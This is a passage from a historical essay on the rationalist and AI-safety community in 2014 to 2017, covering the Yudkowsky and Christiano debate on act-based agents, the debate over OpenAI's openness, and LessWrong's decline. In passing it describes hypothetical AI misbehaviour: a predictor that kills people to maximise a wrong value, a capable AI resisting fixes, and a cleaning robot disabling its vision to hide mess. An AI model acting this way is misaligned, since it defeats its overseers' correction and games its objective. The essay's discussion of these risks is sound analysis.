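In a long reply, dated 31 December 2015 in another copy of the exchange, Yudkowsky mostly accepted the claim about accurate predictions but doubted that they would be accurate enough. He imagined ten barrels that a person can see into and an AI cannot. The first nine hold red balls, and each time the person says "red". The tenth holds white balls, but the AI predicts "red" again. The person would find this mistake absurd, though the guess was reasonable given the AI's evidence. He added that small errors might accumulate. If a person would give some vital instruction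 about once in a hundred rounds, the best guess for any single round is that it won't come. A pseudo-genie that made this guess every time would never get the instruction.

The argument continued under a third page, Arbital's copy of Christiano's post on "act-based" agents, his name for a family of designs that includes this one. There he reported Yudkowsky's objection that a system predicting people might model them as maximising a slightly wrong idea of value, and then kill them to maximise it. Christiano was "not impressed", because any human would see that the prediction was comically bad. Ryan Carey, one of the few other people to join in, sided partly with Yudkowsky. He agreed that actions close to what people normally do would probably be safe, but thought that a system searching for the best possible action could end up far outside that range.

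Under another Arbital page, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed how to find out who was right. Christiano wanted to turn as many safety problems as possible into ordinary machine learning problems and see which ones proved hard. Yudkowsky worried that no test would settle the question in time, because a simple system could appear to have learned a concept perfectly and still fail when it became far more capable. But he did not object to trying both approaches in parallel.

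### Who could join in

This exchange seems unlikely to have happened on LessWrong in 2015. Christiano described the point about the pseudo-genie as "one step of ten" in his approach, and the two men wrote several thousand words about it without having to explain why AI might be dangerous. Downvotes could not hide what they wrote, either. Each made the other state his claims more exactly, and by the end they had narrowed much of the dispute to how well an AI could predict people.

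However, hardly anyone else took part in Arbital, which was not open to outsiders at the time. It therefore had no critics like su3su2u1, who had forced MIRI's supporters on Tumblr to say what the institute was for, or like the critic of the new forum on LessWrong who had helped to get its rules changed. Researchers at AI companies, who were beginning to publish safety papers, had little reason to look at Arbital.

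Newcomers had a harder time on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum than they would have had on the old LessWrong, where a beginner could post a rough idea in Discussion and learn what was wrong with it. The forum expected good work first, and its members were busy. When Raymond Arnold announced a replacement in July 2018, in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, one reason he gave was that the existing forum made it hard to bring in new researchers. A larger and noisier forum would probably have given more people a chance to learn how to do the mathematics, though it might not have produced better work in those years.

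Even experts had trouble following debates spread across several sites. A reader who wanted both sides of the argument about approval needed Christiano's posts on Medium and the comments on several Arbital pages. Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018) continued the argument on the relaunched LessWrong. Andreev thought that people in the community very rarely summarised a debate for others. The best recent exception he could think of was Jessica Taylor, who had mediated a discussion between Yudkowsky and Christiano and then written it up. Issa Rice later collected objections to Christiano's designs from several sites in *Possibility of act-based agents*, a page of personal notes, and qualified the summary of Christiano's replies with "as far as i know".

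## AI risk becomes a mainstream subject, 2014 to 2017

While Yudkowsky and Christiano were arguing on Arbital, the subject of AI risk was reaching newspapers, universities and some of the richest people in technology. LessWrong was connected to each of the main public events, though often only distantly.

| Date | Event | Connection with LessWrong |
|---|---|---|
| July 2014 | Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* | Bostrom had contributed to Overcoming Bias, and LessWrong held a reading group on the book |
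| January 2015 | Puerto Rico conference and open letter on AI research | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the host, the Future of Life Institute, had come to the subject through Yudkowsky's writing |
| January 2015 | Elon Musk gives the institute $10 million for research | Benja Fallenstein of MIRI and Kaj Sotala received grants from the programme |
| December 2015 | Musk, Sam Altman and others launch OpenAI | indirect, through Bostrom's book |
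| June 2016 | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Christiano, one of its six authors, had posted on LessWrong |
| January 2017 | Asilomar conference and its 23 principles for AI | Yudkowsky attended, and Alexander wrote about it on his blog |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy grants OpenAI $30 million | Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grant-maker, had published his criticisms of MIRI on LessWrong in 2012 |

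Bostrom argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could control the future, and that many goals its makers might carelessly give it would lead to disaster. Yudkowsky had been making much the same argument for years, but Bostrom was an Oxford professor published by a university press, and he wrote for people who had never heard of the Sequences. Musk recommended the book on Twitter within weeks of its publication.

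Readers had to accept even less to agree with the later documents. The Puerto Rico letter called for research to make AI robust and beneficial without mentioning extinction, so people who found that idea far-fetched could still sign. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and their colleagues, used the example of a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase to clean faster, or disable its own vision so that it finds no mess. Machine learning researchers could work on both problems without having an opinion about superintelligence. MIRI's own forum had mostly excluded this kind of work.

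Nearly all these connections came through people who had read or written for LessWrong years earlier, and only the reading group took place on the site itself. The connections are weak evidence of LessWrong's influence, since Musk and Altman could easily have come across Bostrom's book without it.

The means of influence had changed since 2012, when any LessWrong member could answer Karnofsky's criticisms of MIRI. In 2017 his organisation made a grant to OpenAI and he joined its board. A commenter on the later LessWrong post *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* described the strategy as exchanging money for a board seat and the promotion of safety-conscious employees. The commenter thought this was a pretty good way to have an effect, but suspected that each organisation had been trying to capture the other.

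### The Effective Altruism Forum

The Effective Altruism Forum opened in September 2014 on a copy of LessWrong's software. It became the main new home for non-mathematical arguments about AI risk, such as whether donations should go to reducing it or to buying malaria nets. Users could post there, unlike on Slate Star Codex, and its subject was narrower than LessWrong's. One participant in the June 2015 thread about the scattered sites liked effective altruism because it lacked what they saw as LessWrong's unnecessary oddities. Someone replied that most people also find it very odd to value strangers' welfare as much as their family's.

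The forum's administrator admitted in the same thread that it had always risked splitting up existing discussion without generating any of its own. The forum stayed small, with Google Analytics recording 314,789 pageviews in its first year and 345,832 in its second, or about 860 and 945 a day. One analyst estimated that LessWrong's traffic was five to ten times higher, which would put it between 4,700 and 9,500 pageviews a day in the forum's second year, below its level of January 2010.

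Most people came to the new forum for reasons other than AI risk. Traffic peaked in December and January, when many people decide where to donate. The five most viewed pages were three introductions to effective altruism and its ideas, a piece about donating to Wikipedia's parent foundation, and an essay on efficient charity that Alexander had first posted on LessWrong. Most other posts got nearly all their readers within a few days, so even a good argument about AI soon got few new readers unless somebody linked to it again.

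The fastest growth was on the website of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that published its own advice and whose visitors mostly came to read. It had 149,164 unique visitors in 2014 and 834,310 in the first eleven months of 2016. The forum had 66,384 in 2015 and 76,712 in 2016.

LessWrong still mattered as a way into effective altruism. In late 2015 a volunteer group ran a survey that received 2,352 usable responses from self-identified effective altruists. One in five had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong, the most common answer. Personal connections accounted for 11 per cent, as did books, articles and blog posts together. Another fifth skipped the question, so LessWrong's share of the answers was about a quarter.

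The organisers warned that they had sought respondents where they expected to find effective altruists, so the sample may not represent the whole movement. The survey also asked how people had first heard of the movement, which for some was years earlier. The quarter who named LessWrong could therefore reflect the site's busy period more than its condition in 2015. People who arrived through LessWrong did not usually put AI first. Global poverty was the top priority for 37 per cent of the sample, and the next most popular cause, research into which causes matter most, had only 9.4 per cent, so AI risk must have had less.

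### OpenAI and the case against openness

OpenAI launched on 11 December 2015, while LessWrong's members were still discussing whether to close their site to new posts. It was a non-profit research laboratory chaired by Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, and Musk. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) also listed Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn and the investor Peter Thiel among its backers. In the press release, reproduced in Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015), the founders wrote that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely".

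Altman was less guarded in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, saying that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. Levy asked whether this would help a "Dr Evil". Altman answered that many AIs would work together to stop an occasional bad actor, much as the good majority of people can contain a few criminals. He was more afraid of a single AI with nothing to counteract it.

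MIRI covered OpenAI's launch the same day in a blog post, *OpenAI and other news* (2015), which also reported that on 3 December the University of Cambridge and three partners had launched the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence with a grant of $15 million over ten years. On LessWrong, one participant in *Introducing OpenAI* welcomed the new laboratory, saying that AI safety had several think tanks, including MIRI, but no real research organisation. Another linked to a comment they had left on Hacker News about whether AI for everyone would be a good thing. Somebody replied that they had already admired the comment there, and had clicked the username and found a link to a LessWrong profile.

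The objection that spread most widely was Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), which appeared on Slate Star Codex on 17 December and drew 798 comments. Alexander imagined people in 1920 who fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. They invent a bomb that anyone can build from the parts of a Model T Ford, and they send the instructions to every household. If a builder makes a mistake, the bomb blows up a hemisphere. The plan prevents a monopoly, but both hemispheres are destroyed within a week.

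He then replaced Dr Evil with a race between two developers. Dr Good knows that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity, so he will test for as long as it takes. Dr Amoral only cares about finishing first, and will win any fair race because testing is slow. The hope had been that the best researchers would all join Dr Good. But if Dr Good publishes his designs, Dr Amoral can download them, skip the tests and switch the machine on, so the most careless person in the world determines how soon the AI is running.

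This would be a disaster only if AI improved very suddenly. Alexander thought this "hard takeoff" was plausible, partly because something like it had happened before. Evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but people went from spears to nuclear weapons in a few tens of thousands. He suspected that once researchers could build something as intelligent as a cow, they might reach human intelligence mostly by simulating more neurons.

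Alexander's argument also depends on AI being hard to control. Tens of millions of people use Google Maps every day, and it still occasionally suggests driving off a cliff. Google can fix the program, but an AI more capable than its makers might resist the fix. Tests on a weak version could not guarantee that a superhuman version would stay safe, because the stronger one would have many more ways to cause trouble. Alexander thought that a lot of careful testing at the weak stage might still prevent disaster, but that publishing the program would remove this chance, because Dr Amoral would not wait for the results.

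Alexander also doubted that openness would protect anyone from a tyrant. He argued that if AI develops slowly, a government can break up a company that becomes too powerful, but if it develops so quickly that its owner could defeat the US military before anyone reacted, publishing the designs gives Dr Evil the same power. This is a strong objection to Altman's reasoning, but Alexander dealt with the danger of concentrated power rather quickly. He assumed that governments would notice it and act, and thought even Google taking over the world would be a minor problem compared with extinction. Someone who found a hard takeoff unlikely had little reason to rank extinction so far above concentrated power.

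Alexander also quoted the founders' aim without the word "safely", which both Conn and MIT Technology Review included. Either he dropped it or OpenAI had changed the wording in the meantime. Without it, the plan sounds more reckless, because "safely" was a hint that the founders might hold something back.

### What the founders said in private

OpenAI's founders had discussed limits on openness well before the launch. *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation of court documents on the relaunched LessWrong, begins with a message from Altman to Musk in May 2015. Altman thought that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. In June he expected a continuing conversation about which work to release and which to withhold. Three weeks before the launch, he planned to require board approval before releasing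 any technology that might endanger humanity, which is hard to reconcile with what he told Levy.

Alexander's essay reached them on 2 January 2016, when Demis Hassabis emailed Musk a link to it. Hassabis was the head of DeepMind, the competitor whose success Musk feared most. He wrote that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might make things worse, and he asked for Musk's counter-arguments. The compilation blacks out the sender's name, but a document from the 2026 trial of *Musk v. Altman*, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), shows it. As a competitor, Hassabis had his own reasons to want OpenAI to reconsider, whether or not his argument was right.

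Musk forwarded the email within minutes, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading researcher, answered in less than an hour. He accurately summarised the essay's argument that if there is a hard takeoff, and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, then publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person who has enough hardware. He wrote that as AI came closer, "it will make sense to start being less open". He thought that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that OpenAI did not have to share the science. Sharing was right for the time being, he added, because it attracted recruits. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

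Sutskever had therefore privately accepted the core of Alexander's argument sixteen days after its publication. In March, Greg Brockman, another founder, drafted a more cautious reply to *Wired* and cleared it with Musk. He wrote that OpenAI would give away its research in the short term, but that later it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. The email exchange became public only in March 2024, when OpenAI (2024) cited it as proof that Musk had never expected the company to release its most advanced AI as open source.

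### Who answered whom

The philosopher Patrick Lin objected to OpenAI for different reasons. On 15 December 2015 he asked who would define a good outcome for humanity, and pointed out that some of the backers had libertarian views the public might not share (Stanford Center for Internet and Society, 2015). Two days later Alexander argued that if anybody could control the first superintelligence, even Dr Evil, people should cry tears of joy. He did not mention Lin or give a real answer to Lin's question.

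By March 2016, even people who followed the subject closely were unsure what OpenAI was for. One of them, a blogger, had included OpenAI in a long list of everybody working on AI safety because Musk and Altman talked so much about the danger. In *Confusion on OpenAI's relationship to the field of AI safety* (2016), the blogger reported hearing several times that OpenAI did no such work. Rob Bensinger of MIRI and Viktoriya Krakovna of the Future of Life Institute were among those who doubted that it would start soon. The blogger pieced together an explanation from these conversations, an article by Nate Soares on the kinds of safety research, and objections by Alexander and Jim Babcock.

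The post received one comment, from someone who had talked to Sutskever a few months earlier and gathered that OpenAI was interested in safety but did not plan to work on it for a year or two. The post's writer needed this information but had evidently not heard it in the three months since the launch. It was soon out of date, because *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which John Schulman of OpenAI co-wrote, came out in June.

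Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin who had started a petition for openness about how AI works and what people use it for, answered Alexander two days after that blog post. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2016) said he hoped to turn public opinion against large, secret AI projects. He also addressed whether takeoff would be fast or slow, basing his argument on the amount of computing the first human-level AI would require.

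Hardware was a weak point in Alexander's story. His Dr Amoral puts the downloaded plans into a supercomputer, whereas Sutskever specified someone with an overwhelming amount of hardware. If only a few organisations can afford the machines, publishing a design does not enable the most careless person in the world to use it. It could still help the most careless of those organisations, which may be bad enough. Hibbard made his case on his own university web page, where few of the people who had argued in the comments on Alexander's essay were likely to see it.

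By the spring of 2016, Bostrom had concluded that openness about safety measures and goals was probably good, but that openness about source code and scientific results could make the race between AI developers closer just as advanced AI arrived. Developers who took any precaution that slowed them down might then be unable to win. O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2016), a daily column for programmers, reported this conclusion.

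Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, extended Bostrom's distinction. She thought papers and data were safer to publish than code because it is hard to rebuild a working system from a description. She also suggested publishing the code that defines an AI's objective while withholding the code that pursues it, so that outsiders could check what the system was for. This would work only if people could tell from reading the objective whether it was a good one, and Alexander had worried about systems that follow their instructions exactly and still do something nobody wanted.

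Krakovna opened her article by listing the debate so far: OpenAI's announcement, Alexander's essay, one response to it and Bostrom's paper. She posted the article on her blog, and the Future of Life Institute republished it, as it had Alexander's essay. Alexander later revised his essay on Slate Star Codex, but the institute's copy still has the earlier opening, which the first commenter on his blog quotes.

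The argument eventually returned to LessWrong in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*. The post accepts that DeepMind might be dangerous but argues that a close competitor makes it more so, and that OpenAI's published results help create further competitors who may care less about safety. It refers readers to Alexander and Bostrom. Most of the critics could therefore build on Alexander's essay wherever they were writing. They seldom answered one another, and the founders answered them mainly in private.

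### Did the dispersal hurt?

Anna Salamon of CFAR argued at the end of 2016 that the community needed one shared place to talk, and the OpenAI debate gives her argument some support. The person who kept the list of safety organisations would probably have got an answer sooner on a busy LessWrong, where somebody who knew Sutskever might have read the question within hours. Hibbard could have posted his point about computing power directly beneath the claim it challenged. Lin's question came from outside the community and might have gone unanswered anyway.

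It is much less clear that a shared forum would have changed what OpenAI did. Altman and Musk planned the laboratory by private email for more than six months, so nobody on a public site could object during that time. The best public objection reached the founders just over two weeks after it appeared. Hassabis, who sent it to Musk, assumed that Musk had already seen it. He probably would not have sent a thread from a forum known for Roko's basilisk. In this case a popular blog served some of the purposes of a shared forum, but only for its owner. Babcock had also objected, but neither Hibbard nor Krakovna mentioned him.

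The opposite view, which resembles the booster rocket account, is that AI risk became respectable because the work moved from a forum into institutions. The Leverhulme grant, Musk's gift and Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI came to $55 million in a little over two years. OpenAI had also announced $1 billion in commitments, though it later said that Musk gave less than $45 million and other donors more than $90 million. Academic posts and salaries let people work full time on questions they had once discussed in their spare time, and a machine learning researcher could cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* without explaining LessWrong.

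The field grew while the forum shrank, but this is only a correlation. The forum's decline began in 2011 or 2012, before most of this money arrived, and research centres could have been founded without LessWrong failing. AI was also improving fast, and AlphaGo's victories would have made people take the subject more seriously whatever had happened to the forum. The field's growth may even have contributed to the forum's decline, since people hired to do safety research had less time to write for a forum and could talk to their colleagues instead.

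Judging the institutions by 2014 to 2017 alone also makes them look stronger than they were, because they were drawing on readers whom LessWrong had attracted earlier. Christiano, Fallenstein and Sotala had been active there before its steep decline. A student who might have discovered AI risk on a livelier LessWrong in 2016 would not normally have looked for a research job until several years later, so the field could keep growing for some time before anyone noticed that such people were missing.

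## What people said had gone wrong, 2015 to 2017

Some of the longest threads in the original LessWrong's last two years were about why people had left it. Vaniver's December 2015 proposal to repair or close the site drew 313 comments. An appeal to revive it a year later drew 365, and a September 2017 plan to replace it drew 296.

### Repair it or close it

Vaniver, who compared the site to a booster rocket, also suggested that by about 2012 its writers had said most of what there was to say about rationality, and that nobody knew what should come next. Writers couldn't tell whether some topics, most obviously effective altruism, belonged on LessWrong at all, or whether to post an idea in Main, Discussion or an open thread. People who were unsure often posted nothing, so fewer readers came, which gave the remaining writers less reason to post. He quoted a member who had found that only seven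 people had earned more than 100 karma in the previous month.

He then asked which of LessWrong's jobs still needed a forum. Research and charity work needed organisations with staff, and practical training needed workshops. He thought something else might do each of the three remaining jobs better.

| Job | What might do it better |
|---|---|
| Directing the community's attention to news and good writing | a page of links on Reddit, or an online magazine with an editor |
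| Welcoming newcomers and teaching them the basics | pages that the whole community edits, as on Wikipedia, or a question-and-answer site |
| Helping people find meetups | a directory like the one effective altruists used, or Facebook groups |

Vaniver leaned towards keeping the site only as an archive, and suggested closing it to new posts at the end of December or on 5 March, the anniversary of its opening. He expected the old essays to keep attracting newcomers, and did not want those readers to think the few people still posting were typical rationalists. He wanted replacements ready before the closure.

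A member who mapped everyone's opinions reported that most of those who replied wanted the site open. One objected that Wikipedia is a fine reference work but a poor place to find encouragement. A question-and-answer site works when people have specific questions, and a newcomer who has just begun to doubt how they think about everything doesn't have a specific question. Vaniver agreed that this was hard, because programmers can copy and run a stranger's faulty code but can't reproduce a stranger's procrastination in the same way.

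One member objected more generally that people who sense a problem are too eager to act. Vaniver answered that they had already waited a long time. Members had been discussing the decline since 2013, and he had once thought it was acceptable himself. The member replied that if people keep debating whether to close a site, they will eventually close it. If each debate has a 5 per cent chance of ending in a final decision to close, the chance that the site has closed after twenty debates is about 64 per cent (1 − 0.95^20), even if closing was a bad idea every time. The member therefore thought people should demand stronger reasons for closing as the years went by.

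The replies also gave two opposite accounts of what had driven writers off. The former top-ten contributor said he had left because the quality had fallen. Weak posts were almost as visible as strong ones, so he wanted editors to publish one excellent article a week and nothing else. Another member thought that demands for rigour and fully developed ideas had made posting unsatisfying for people who used to do it well. A third pointed out that the early site could be selective because it had plenty of good posts. The weekly article proposal therefore had a serious problem, because by 2015 it was far from clear who would write the articles.

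### What survey respondents asked for

The 2016 survey reached a much wider group. Its organiser, Namespace, asked what had been wrong with LessWrong at its peak and what was wrong with it in 2016, but forgot to ask what had been good about it, so the written answers are one-sided. He sorted the answers by hand and warned that the categories were rough.

The most common complaint about the site's philosophy was narrow scholarship, with 20 mentions, followed by arrogance with 16, and too much theory and lack of rigour with 14 each. Twelve people called the community unwelcoming, 12 called it too theoretical, and 11 complained of groupthink. The answers about the present were much the same, except that many more people wrote that the site was dead. These are small numbers in a survey of about 3,000 people. A reader who went through the data found that the complaints were only weakly correlated,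 so no large group shared a single grievance. People who had both read and commented on LessWrong had more complaints than others, and theirs were more often about jargon, overly high standards and the design of the website.

Respondents also said what they would want more or less of in a successor.

| | More | Same | Less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing ideas against data | 78% | 21% | 1% |
| Attention to outside sources | 71% | 28% | 1% |
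| Focus on action in the real world | 54% | 41% | 5% |
| Self-improvement | 51% | 40% | 9% |
| AI | 13% | 56% | 31% |

AI was the only subject in the table that more people wanted to reduce than to expand, by about five to two. Yudkowsky had hoped that people who came to read about reasoning would come to share his worry about AI, but a large minority evidently still preferred the original subject. However, 69 per cent wanted at least as much about AI as before. Active members made proportionately fewer complaints about the focus on AI than other respondents did, so that focus is unlikely to have caused the forum's decline.

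When asked whether they would rejoin, 557 people said yes, 205 said yes on certain conditions, and 216 said no. Another 668 said they had never left, although only 353 had called themselves active on the site. Namespace supposed that many had read the question as being about the community. Including the 215 people who went to meetups, 77 of whom were also active on the site, raises the total from 353 to 491, but this still leaves more than a quarter of the 668 unexplained. Willingness to return is therefore hard to measure from these answers.

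The write-in conditions were easier to interpret. Above all, people wanted something worth reading, and Namespace concluded that improving the software would not solve this. He also saw that the wishes in the table would be hard to meet, because rigorous investigation is hard work ("Frankly, it's not fun") and nobody was offering to pay for it. The lack of good posts explains why readers stayed away in 2016, but not why the writers had stopped.

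### Salamon's argument for one conversation

The fullest case for repairing the site came from Anna Salamon, who ran CFAR. Salamon (2016), in *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus*, built it up in six steps:

1. The world is in a "deadly puzzle" and will need extraordinarily good thinking to survive it.
2. The rationalists, the effective altruists and others working on the survival of humanity have a real chance of helping, as their record partly shows.
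3. To do so they must think together, in a way that accumulates. This means technical problems in AI safety, but also the wider situation and the habits of thought and conversation that make progress possible.
4. Accumulating is easier in a single conversation, where people answer one another, share terms, build on arguments they have already accepted and have to deal with errors that others point out.
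5. A single conversation is easier if there is one set of posts that everyone can be assumed to have read. LessWrong used to supply it.
6. Nothing supplies it now. People still write good essays, but a writer can't count on a response from the rest of the community, or on anyone objecting if a later essay ignores the evidence.

The first three steps tie the argument to AI risk and make it urgent. A reader who found them overblown could still accept the last three, but would then have no more reason to revive LessWrong than any other pleasant forum. The fourth step is the weakest, because science accumulates knowledge across thousands of journals. Oliver Habryka, the programmer who led the rebuilding of the site in 2017, later partly answered this objection. He said that physicists publish new results in journals and put the best of them in textbooks, which the next generation reads. He compared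 the rationalists to physicists with no journals and only one textbook, which was about ten years old.

Elo, one of the site's more active members, disagreed that the community needed one place, arguing that good articles spread through a network of blogs and friends. *Crony Beliefs*, a recent essay, had appeared on LessWrong only as a link, yet everybody seemed to know it.

Salamon replied that the problem was what people could assume others had read. Two people can rely on a post in a discussion only if both have read it and each knows that the other has. If *p* is the chance that a given person has read the post, she put the chance of this at roughly *p*². A writer needs this to hold for most of an audience, perhaps *p*³, and for every post the argument relies on. If *p* falls from 0.9 to 0.5, *p*⁴ falls from about 0.66 to 0.06. Even when half the community has read an essay, which counts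 as a success, a writer who needs it as a premise will have to explain it again.

Salamon admitted that she didn't know how to model this more coherently. Her formula exaggerates the effect because it multiplies the chances as if they were independent, when people who have read one well-known post are more likely to have read the next. But she was right about the direction of the effect, and other members recognised the experience. One well-connected member had a friend who wanted to tell the rationalist community about a new book. A stranger would have had trouble finding out whom to ask, and even this member could only advise his friend to post on LessWrong, where few would see it, and then let the member tell people he knew.

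Members also argued over whether shared terms improve thinking. One cited "motte and bailey", the philosopher Nicholas Shackel's name for defending a bold claim by retreating to a modest one when challenged. Alexander had popularised the term in a political essay on Slate Star Codex, so linking to his explanation in an unrelated discussion risked starting a quarrel about politics. Another member replied that such names let people avoid thinking. A believer who says that God is the order and love in the universe may be looking for common ground with an atheist. If the atheist calls this a motte and bailey and walks away, he misses a chance to find a claim they could both examine. A third member thought that names help people correct their mistakes. Effective altruists had once relied heavily on "replaceability", the idea that if you turn down a job, somebody else will do it. Because the idea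 had a name, they could notice that they were overusing it and use it less.

Sarah Constantin posted an essay called *A Return to Discussion* about three hours before Salamon's appeal. The essay scored 58 points and drew 32 comments, while Salamon's appeal scored 176 points. Old members came back and posted heavily for a week or two.

### Owners, writers and links

Alexandros, who had compiled the data behind the 2014 charts of the Discussion section, gave the most substantial reply to Salamon in the comments on *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus*. He agreed that the community needed a centre but thought LessWrong was the wrong kind of site for it.

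Alexandros's first complaint was that nobody knew who was in charge. He said Yudkowsky had set the site's culture and then left without admitting that the experiment had failed, and as far as he knew, Yudkowsky could still veto changes. The page carried three organisations' logos. He considered a part-time team of developers hardly better than none, since having no team would at least invite somebody to step forward. The replies supported his complaint. Several people wanted to put Vaniver in sole charge, but when one asked who had the authority to appoint him, they were told that somebody would have to find the relevant people at MIRI and Trike Apps and talk to them.

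Alexandros also thought a community blog was bound to fail because "Strong writers enjoy their independence". In his view, LessWrong had lost Robin Hanson on its first day by requiring people to post on the site if they wanted a discussion there. He wanted to archive the old site and proposed a link aggregator modelled on Hacker News, with one clear leader and advice from the prominent writers. He thought vague promises of something better, such as Arbital's, would only make people wait.

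Writers' incentives support his view. One commenter explained that if a new blogger copies every post to LessWrong, Google tends to rank LessWrong's copy above the original, and readers have no reason to visit the blog. Posting a link instead sends readers to the blog. In a much later comment in *sunwillrise's Shortform*, Gwern Branwen described a similar incentive, saying that the more he had invested in his own site, the more reason he had to write for it.

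Standards were another obstacle. The blogger behind *Put A Num On It!* admired the old LessWrong because almost every post was good, but found posting there intimidating for the same reason. His own blog covered basketball statistics and Pokémon in a lighter tone. He thought any shared site would need either strict standards, which would exclude posts like his, or loose ones, which would bring in more of the diaspora but make the site less consistent.

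But people had already tried an aggregator. The subreddit r/RationalistDiaspora had never caught on. LessWrong was accepting links by November 2016, but those that members shared in one week of June 2017 drew few comments. An aggregator would have let writers keep their blogs, but not given them a reason to answer one another, which was the part of the conversation Salamon missed most. LessWrong had also grown for two years without Hanson.

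### The site's reputation

Alexandros compared LessWrong to Myspace and Yahoo, whose once-fashionable names were now hard to rescue, and mentioned Roko's basilisk in particular. When Roko posted the argument in July 2010, Yudkowsky rebuked him angrily, deleted the post and banned discussion of it for about five years. The ban made the idea famous, and many people who had never visited LessWrong knew the site as the forum whose members feared a future computer would torture them, though few members seem to have believed the argument.

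One person in the thread avoided mentioning having attended a CFAR workshop, because listeners might reply "those basilisk people, right?" In the 2016 survey, one respondent called the basilisk silly and mildly off-putting, a devil to go with the AI messiah. Another regretted that the ridicule had kept people from considering more plausible ideas of the same kind.

A member who replied to Alexandros did not think the basilisk was the main reason for LessWrong's bad name. He thought the site had begun with readers who wanted to learn to reason better, then wasted that start by letting in a crowd who had not read the Sequences and only wanted to debate philosophy. He had almost stopped commenting because it was no longer rewarding. Another member agreed that telling people to read the Sequences had saved a lot of trouble, since nobody had to argue with each newcomer who asked whether anything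 was real. A third wrote that the site looked like a cult because he had too often followed such advice and found his own objection already there in the comments under the essay, unanswered.

Traffic was rising fast when the basilisk affair happened and kept rising for most of a year afterward, so the affair did not start the decline. It could have done harm more slowly, by making successful people reluctant to publish under LessWrong's name.

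### Alexander's eight causes and Habryka's reply

In a Reddit comment dated 15 August 2017 on the EA Forum, Scott Alexander listed eight causes of the decline, and embarrassment was central to his explanation. The first two causes concerned abilities he thought only Yudkowsky had. Yudkowsky could make decision theory, self-help and metaphysics feel like parts of one philosophy. When others wrote about the same subjects, the result was a bulletin board where each reader skipped most of the posts. Yudkowsky could also be unusual without seeming like a crank. Other writers tended to be dull or to come across as cranks, so somebody complained about whatever they posted.

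Three more causes concerned the people the site attracted. Its topics appealed to cranks. Its style invited imitation, and some newcomers wrote about using Bayes' theorem to improve their group houses, until the community looked like a parody of itself. Accomplished engineers and physicists shared the forum with very bright, lonely teenagers who had decided that this was their tribe, and little suited both groups.

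Alexander then blamed the rules. The custom against discussing politics was neither spelled out nor enforced well, so occasionally a new convert to social justice would argue that patriarchy was the real unfriendly AI, or someone on the right would start a crusade about race. Moderators could not stop Eugine_Nier from abusing the voting system. The division between Main and Discussion made things worse because few people felt confident enough to post in Main. Nearly everything went into Discussion, which was meant for casual remarks, and some of those who did post in Main did not know what others expected.

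The eighth cause followed from the rest. Rationalists came to regard LessWrong as a bad place to post, and the people they admired moved to blogs, Tumblr and Facebook, which were hard for outsiders to find. LessWrong remained easy to find, so newcomers kept posting there, which confirmed its reputation. Alexander thought the attempts to revive the site would fail because they addressed only this cycle and part of the problem with Main.

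Habryka answered him in September, in the plan for the new site. He thought the right question was "why should it have succeeded?", because any online forum will decay unless somebody works to prevent it, and nobody at LessWrong had the motivation, authority and money to do so. People could have fixed most of the faults years earlier, but each assumed that someone else would, or that a future project would make the fixes unnecessary.

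He accepted that much of the writing had been embarrassing but thought this was normal. Physics undergraduates, he argued, often give naive answers when asked how to improve society or run a research programme. Universities take at least four years to turn students into people who can contribute, and in the meantime somebody has to hear their bad ideas and explain what is wrong with them. From interviews with LessWrong's leading commenters, he estimated that most had needed three to six months before they were comfortable commenting often, and six to eight before they posted often. He thought the mistake was showing every beginner's essay to everybody. On the old site, editors had stopped promoting good posts, and Discussion listed the newest posts first, regardless of quality.

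He also did not think Yudkowsky was irreplaceable. He named Muehlhauser, Salamon, Constantin and Alexander himself as people who could write sensibly about the same subjects. They could, but most of them had other jobs or blogs by then. Alexander had also argued that Yudkowsky held the subjects together, and several good writers with separate interests would not necessarily do that.

Habryka had an obvious interest in finding causes that a new team could remove. One veteran who replied to him thought he had missed a different cause, the loss of lazy, insightful and unusual people who argued with each other because they enjoyed it. They left as people across the internet were retreating from long debates, a trend that better software for LessWrong could not reverse.

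### Customs or writers

After the relaunch, members were still arguing about what had gone wrong. In one thread, a commenter blamed the early site's customs, saying they paid too little attention to people's needs and did nothing to prepare new leaders. Another replied that communities gather around a predictable supply of good writing, and that hardly anyone can write well and often. Yudkowsky became inactive, Alexander moved to Slate Star Codex, and the community's intellectual energy followed Alexander.

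The second writer asked for a prediction, or a fact about the past, that could distinguish the two theories. The first said there wasn't one because both were right. LessWrong had failed for lack of good writers, the first argued, and its customs had kept it from retaining the old ones or producing new ones. A third agreed that writers mattered but thought the comments on Slate Star Codex were worse than LessWrong's had been at its best, so a good author evidently wasn't enough to produce good discussion. A fourth suspected that people remembered the best early comments and had forgotten the poor ones.

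A former contributor who had left to work at the medical research company MetaMed described how the two could be connected. The top bloggers had all left for new projects within a short time. The contributor said that accomplished people in any group tend to withdraw and spend their time with one another, which leaves younger members with no one to learn from. The contributor thought it unfair to give the most able people extra duties, but saw no way for a large community to survive unless some of them accepted a few.

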